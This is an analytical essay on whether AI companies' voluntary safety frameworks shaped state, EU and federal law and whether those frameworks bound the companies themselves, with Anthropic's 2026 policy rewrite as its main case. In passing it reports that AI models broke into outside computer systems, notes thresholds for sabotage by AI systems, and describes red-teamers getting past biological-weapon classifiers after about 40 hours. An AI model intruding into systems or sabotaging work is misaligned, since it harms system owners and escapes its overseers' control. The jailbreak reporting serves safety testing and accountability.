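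New York offers better evidence for the critics. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. SB 53, a law modelled on company practice, had become an alternative to a stronger one. Without SB 53 as a model, however, Hochul might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

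The EU has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework much like an RSP, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, and not go ahead with a model while it judges the risk unacceptable. The company still proposes its own standard of acceptable risk, but it has to justify that standard to a regulator that can fine it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs.

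This is the best evidence that company practice can become a template for law. The frameworks shaped how companies comply with the AI Act, but they did not start the process that led to it. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU's institutions reached a political deal on it in December 2023, only months after Anthropic published the first RSP.

Karnofsky responded to the worry that RSPs would hold back stronger laws. He argued that if the public wanted more than companies did, politicians would treat the companies' standards as a minimum. If the public did not want more, the industry's standards would at least contain conditions for a pause. California and New York required companies to publish and follow frameworks, but not to include a promise to pause, a result that fits neither of his scenarios very well.

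In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky imagined lawmakers basing regulations on proven if-then commitments in as little as about two years, after formal industry standards and outside audits had begun to develop. California passed SB 53 within a year, before those standards or audits had matured. Karnofsky also wrote that it was probably too early for law to prescribe particular commitments and suggested that governments encourage companies to write their own, which is fairly close to what SB 53 does.

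### Company lobbying

Companies that have written frameworks have not always supported legislation. OpenAI and Google both had one when they opposed SB 1047. Meta also opposed the bill, but had not yet published a framework. Anthropic had one and eventually gave the bill cautious support.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An agreement with an agency can be voluntary, so the proposal would have let developers substitute a promise for a legal duty. Newsom still signed SB 53 the following month.

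Donors have also funded both sides of the debate over AI laws. Leading the Future, a political fund, started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

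By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes OpenAI's blueprint as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into national law. That would follow the path Christiano hoped for, from company practice to state law to federal law. It would also apply the states' light requirements nationwide, and the law's wording would determine whether states could still set stricter ones.

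### The White House Accord

The federal government chose a voluntary approach instead. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished it by August 1, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish it.

On September 29, after a series of incidents in which AI models had got into outside computer systems, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of oversight:

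- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

None of these layers includes a capability threshold or a condition for stopping, so the accord commits the companies to less than many of them promised in Seoul in 2024. It does give auditors and boards a more definite role. The text leaves open that the measures could later become law, but it creates no new legal duties, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

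Trump called the accord "morally binding". Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it "nonbinding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

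Outside opinion split in a similar way. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left questions open. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes.

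On December 3, the companies agreed on the first deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet every date before anyone outside it knows whether its controls work.

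The accord fits the critics' prediction better than the state laws do. Alarming incidents had created a reason to regulate, yet Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation. But Trump had been resisting new AI safety rules anyway, and might have done so just as firmly if no company had written a framework.

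### The missing comparison

Settling the dispute would require knowing what lawmakers would have done if the companies had promised nothing, which no one can observe. The similarity between SB 53 and the company frameworks shows where legislators got their ideas, but not whether they would otherwise have passed a stronger law, a weaker one or none.

Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington could all read the same company policies, but the results were enforceable duties backed by large fines in Brussels, a transparency law in Sacramento and a voluntary accord in Washington. This weakly suggests that local politics mattered more than the frameworks did. The frameworks may still have had an effect, because the same promises could have strengthened regulation in Europe, where a law was already on its way, and weakened it in Washington, where the president was looking for a reason not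 to regulate.

Records of how particular decisions were made would be better evidence. They would support the critics if they showed a governor's staff advising a veto because companies were already testing their models, and Christiano if they showed legislators dropping a requirement as impractical, then restoring it after seeing a company meet it. The public arguments over SB 1047 were mostly about innovation, the bill's scope and who should regulate, so the frameworks' influence is hard to trace.

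## Whether the promises bound the companies that made them

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its responsible scaling policy is the best test so far of whether a voluntary framework binds the company that wrote it. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' dangers. By early 2026 its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing, within two years, thresholds at which keeping that promise would probably have meant stopping, and they removed the promise before the company reached them.

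### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a lightly edited text from April, still has thresholds but attaches two lists to them. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other covers what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

| If AI systems can | Anthropic plans to | Anthropic recommends that every developer |
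|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Show that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | Show that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably misuse or steal the model |
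| Replace all of a company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Run ambitious security research, monitor all critical development work and publish reviewed risk reports | Show that neither attackers backed by leading states nor its own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

A further threshold covers sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive work. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for this threshold and for known weapons. For the most powerful systems, it recommends a result but promises only to work towards it.

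Appendix A contains what remains of the promise to pause. Anthropic says it will aim to follow the industry recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. TIME reported, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, that the company had also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if its own leaders judged both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

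Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also added risk reports, due every three to six months, that assess the danger from all its models, including those it uses only internally. Outside experts must now review these reports, but only once models reach the most extreme threshold. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review earlier and to approve the reviewers.

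Anthropic has met some of the roadmap's goals. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after starting with only "moderate confidence" of success. A target can therefore lead to work without being binding, although Anthropic did not have to hold back a model to reach this one.

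### The case for dropping the pledge

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The board approved the change unanimously. In its announcement, Anthropic added that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It cited a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

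Karnofsky (2026) gave the fullest defence, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He had wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, give regulators practices to copy, and help people agree on the risks.

He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would probably backfire, because a company may be unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position since May 2025. It could no longer argue convincingly that its models added little to the risk of biological weapons, but more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that stopped at that point would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to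 raise money and recruit. Under affirmative safety, the developer has to prove that its model is safe, so the same lack of evidence would be a reason to stop.

Karnofsky also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would seriously harm the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. Still, his account from inside the company supports what Krueger's allies had argued from outside, that a developer cannot comfortably judge itself when the answer may hurt it. Karnofsky's solution was to remove the requirement to pause or slow down, while Krueger's allies wanted someone other than the developer to make the judgement.

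Karnofsky did not believe that any leading developer would pause or slow down significantly because of a responsible scaling policy, so he saw little harm in admitting it. He and Krueger hardly differ on this point. Karnofsky still thought the policies were worth having for the smaller improvements they could bring.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky acknowledged that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times. He said they had told him to hold the company to its thresholds and had dismissed his warnings that it would change the security requirements before it had to meet them.

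Habryka pointed to a public exchange in which Evan Hubinger was asked when Anthropic would pause and answered by citing the conditions in the RSP. Hubinger objected that he had been explaining what the policy required, and that whether Anthropic might amend it was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

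Most of Habryka's evidence is his own recollection of conversations, and he had criticised the company for years. But the exchange with Hubinger was public, and Karnofsky had no obvious reason to accept blame that Anthropic did not deserve. Anthropic's announcements had also encouraged the strict reading. When it released version 2.0 in October 2024, it said it was making the policy more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards (reproduced in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

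Krueger raised the point with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another Anthropic employee. Hatfield-Dodds had earlier posted some things that would make him quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it. In March 2026, after another forum member asked why version 3 did not count, he answered that updating a policy and violating it were entirely different. He thought version 3 was the better policy now that governments had done less than he had hoped. His examples of real violations included knowingly making misleading statements in a risk report, retaliating against someone who reported a breach, and breaking Appendix A's promises about pausing.

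Krueger replied that most people had probably heard "we won't do this", and not "we won't do this… unless we publicly change our mind first". He was guessing, and admitted that good data would be hard to get. But there had been substantial confusion even among AI safety researchers, and he thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up most of it. By not doing so, it had at least let many people be misled. In Krueger's view, Hatfield-Dodds could either accept that his condition for quitting had been met, argue that the public had always known the promise was revocable, or deny that Anthropic had ever implicitly promised to keep it for good.

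The 2023 text gives the denial the most support, since its amendment clause did not exempt the pause. But the clause mentioned substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic declared no emergency in 2026. It wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful developers set the pace, had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky's statement that the policy had always warned of changes if rivals made no similar commitments fits version 2.0 better than the 2023 text, because version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a threshold without comparable safeguards.

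The claim that the public had always known is harder to defend. Anyone could read the amendment clause, but Habryka had read it and raised it repeatedly, and he says employees told him not to worry. Whether Anthropic misled the public, in Hatfield-Dodds's sense, depends on whether leaving a convenient mistake uncorrected counts as misleading. The evidence that Anthropic did this is much stronger than the evidence that it deliberately deceived people.

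Hatfield-Dodds does not appear to have replied to Krueger. He had already told the previous questioner that he was unlikely to find more public debate worth his time.

If updating a policy never counts as violating it, a company can avoid breaking any commitment by changing it first. In that case, Anthropic's 2023 policy guaranteed only a procedure for changing the policy, though such a procedure can slow a company down. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it, which is why he rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its commitments at any time. Legislators can also repeal a law, but the company it restrains does not make the final decision.

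### ASL-3 and ASL-4

Supporters' best evidence is the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic switched on in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with biological weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, to make the weights harder to steal.

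Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very similar to the RSP. The work needed many teams that had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared, public goal. Later, when staff proposed weakening a protection, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next published report.

Habryka doubted that the result was worth much, because he thought anyone could get a dangerous answer out of a leading model with about ten hours' work, a small delay for someone planning an attack. However, his example involved the nerve agent sarin, and Anthropic's protections at the time were meant for biological weapons. One of the people behind that example said their team later got past the biological safeguards too, after about 40 hours of work, and reported the flaw, which was then fixed. Britain's AI Security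 Institute had needed months to develop a method that worked on many kinds of request. The protections therefore seem to have made misuse harder but not impossible.

This is good evidence that a policy can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that it can make a company give up something it badly wants, since Anthropic itself called the costs of ASL-3 "reasonable".

Anthropic had also adjusted the ASL-3 security standard eight days before announcing that it had activated ASL-3. Version 2.2 of the policy, dated May 14, 2025, made clear that the standard did not require the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had debated the name of RSPs with Habryka, criticised the change as a last-minute weakening. Karnofsky recalled that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. He thought that protection against sophisticated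 insiders had been unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier standard even without its new limits on outgoing data.

In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from May 2025, accused the company of retreating from its promises. By then Anthropic had named some abilities dangerous enough to require protections beyond ASL-3, but had given little detail about those protections. In February 2026 it wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined".

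Whether Anthropic kept this promise depends on whether defining a level means describing only its dangers or also its safeguards. Anthropic had replaced the 2023 text in October 2024, so it could say that it broke no rule in force at the time. Writing a definition would have taken little effort then, but it would have committed the company to particular safeguards that, it later concluded, a single developer might be unable to provide at that level. Anthropic said it could have made the definitions easy to satisfy, but chose not to because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

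### Promises at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

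The clause tells readers in advance that OpenAI may lower its standard, which Anthropic's 2023 policy did only for emergencies. But it also lets the least careful serious competitor lower that standard, and OpenAI would decide whether the conditions were met. OpenAI's framework has also led to safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability and turned on the matching protections as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. As with ASL-3, OpenAI could add these protections and still release the product.

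Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they applied it to the public record of all 16 signatories. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

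These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have sensible reasons not to publish. The study therefore shows that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its word, not that cheating was widespread. The White House commitments also did not require any company to stop building or selling a model, so even a perfect score would not show how a company behaves when keeping a promise conflicts with its commercial interests.

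The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' current practice more broadly, from risk assessment to governance. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control much more powerful AI. Krueger has been one of the index's expert reviewers, and the institute called for a pause in 2023, so the index is not independent support for his position. It is also weak evidence of whether companies keep their promises, because a company that promised very little could do everything it promised and still get a poor grade.

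### Restraint without a promise

Anthropic has made some of its biggest sacrifices for safety since it began removing the pledge. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

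Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed version 3 among nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Calvin also objected that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with state law contained no binding rules on its internal use of models. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that the company could have handled three other items better, including a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

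The Mythos delay does not show that the RSP was binding. None of the capability thresholds in version 3.1 concerns hacking, and Anthropic seems to have held the models back because its leaders thought they should. This supports both Amodei's claim that the company will sometimes give up revenue for safety and Krueger's view that the public is relying on those leaders' judgement, regardless of the policy.

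On November 30, Amodei announced a further delay. To improve its security, Anthropic had put off the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) noted that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage, though it does not prove that the delay cost the company nothing.

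Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. The delay does not clearly contradict him, since it is short and Amodei presented it as a voluntary step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said he hoped to formalise Anthropic's new measures over time. He also proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. Until such laws exist, Anthropic can decide for itself when the delay ends.
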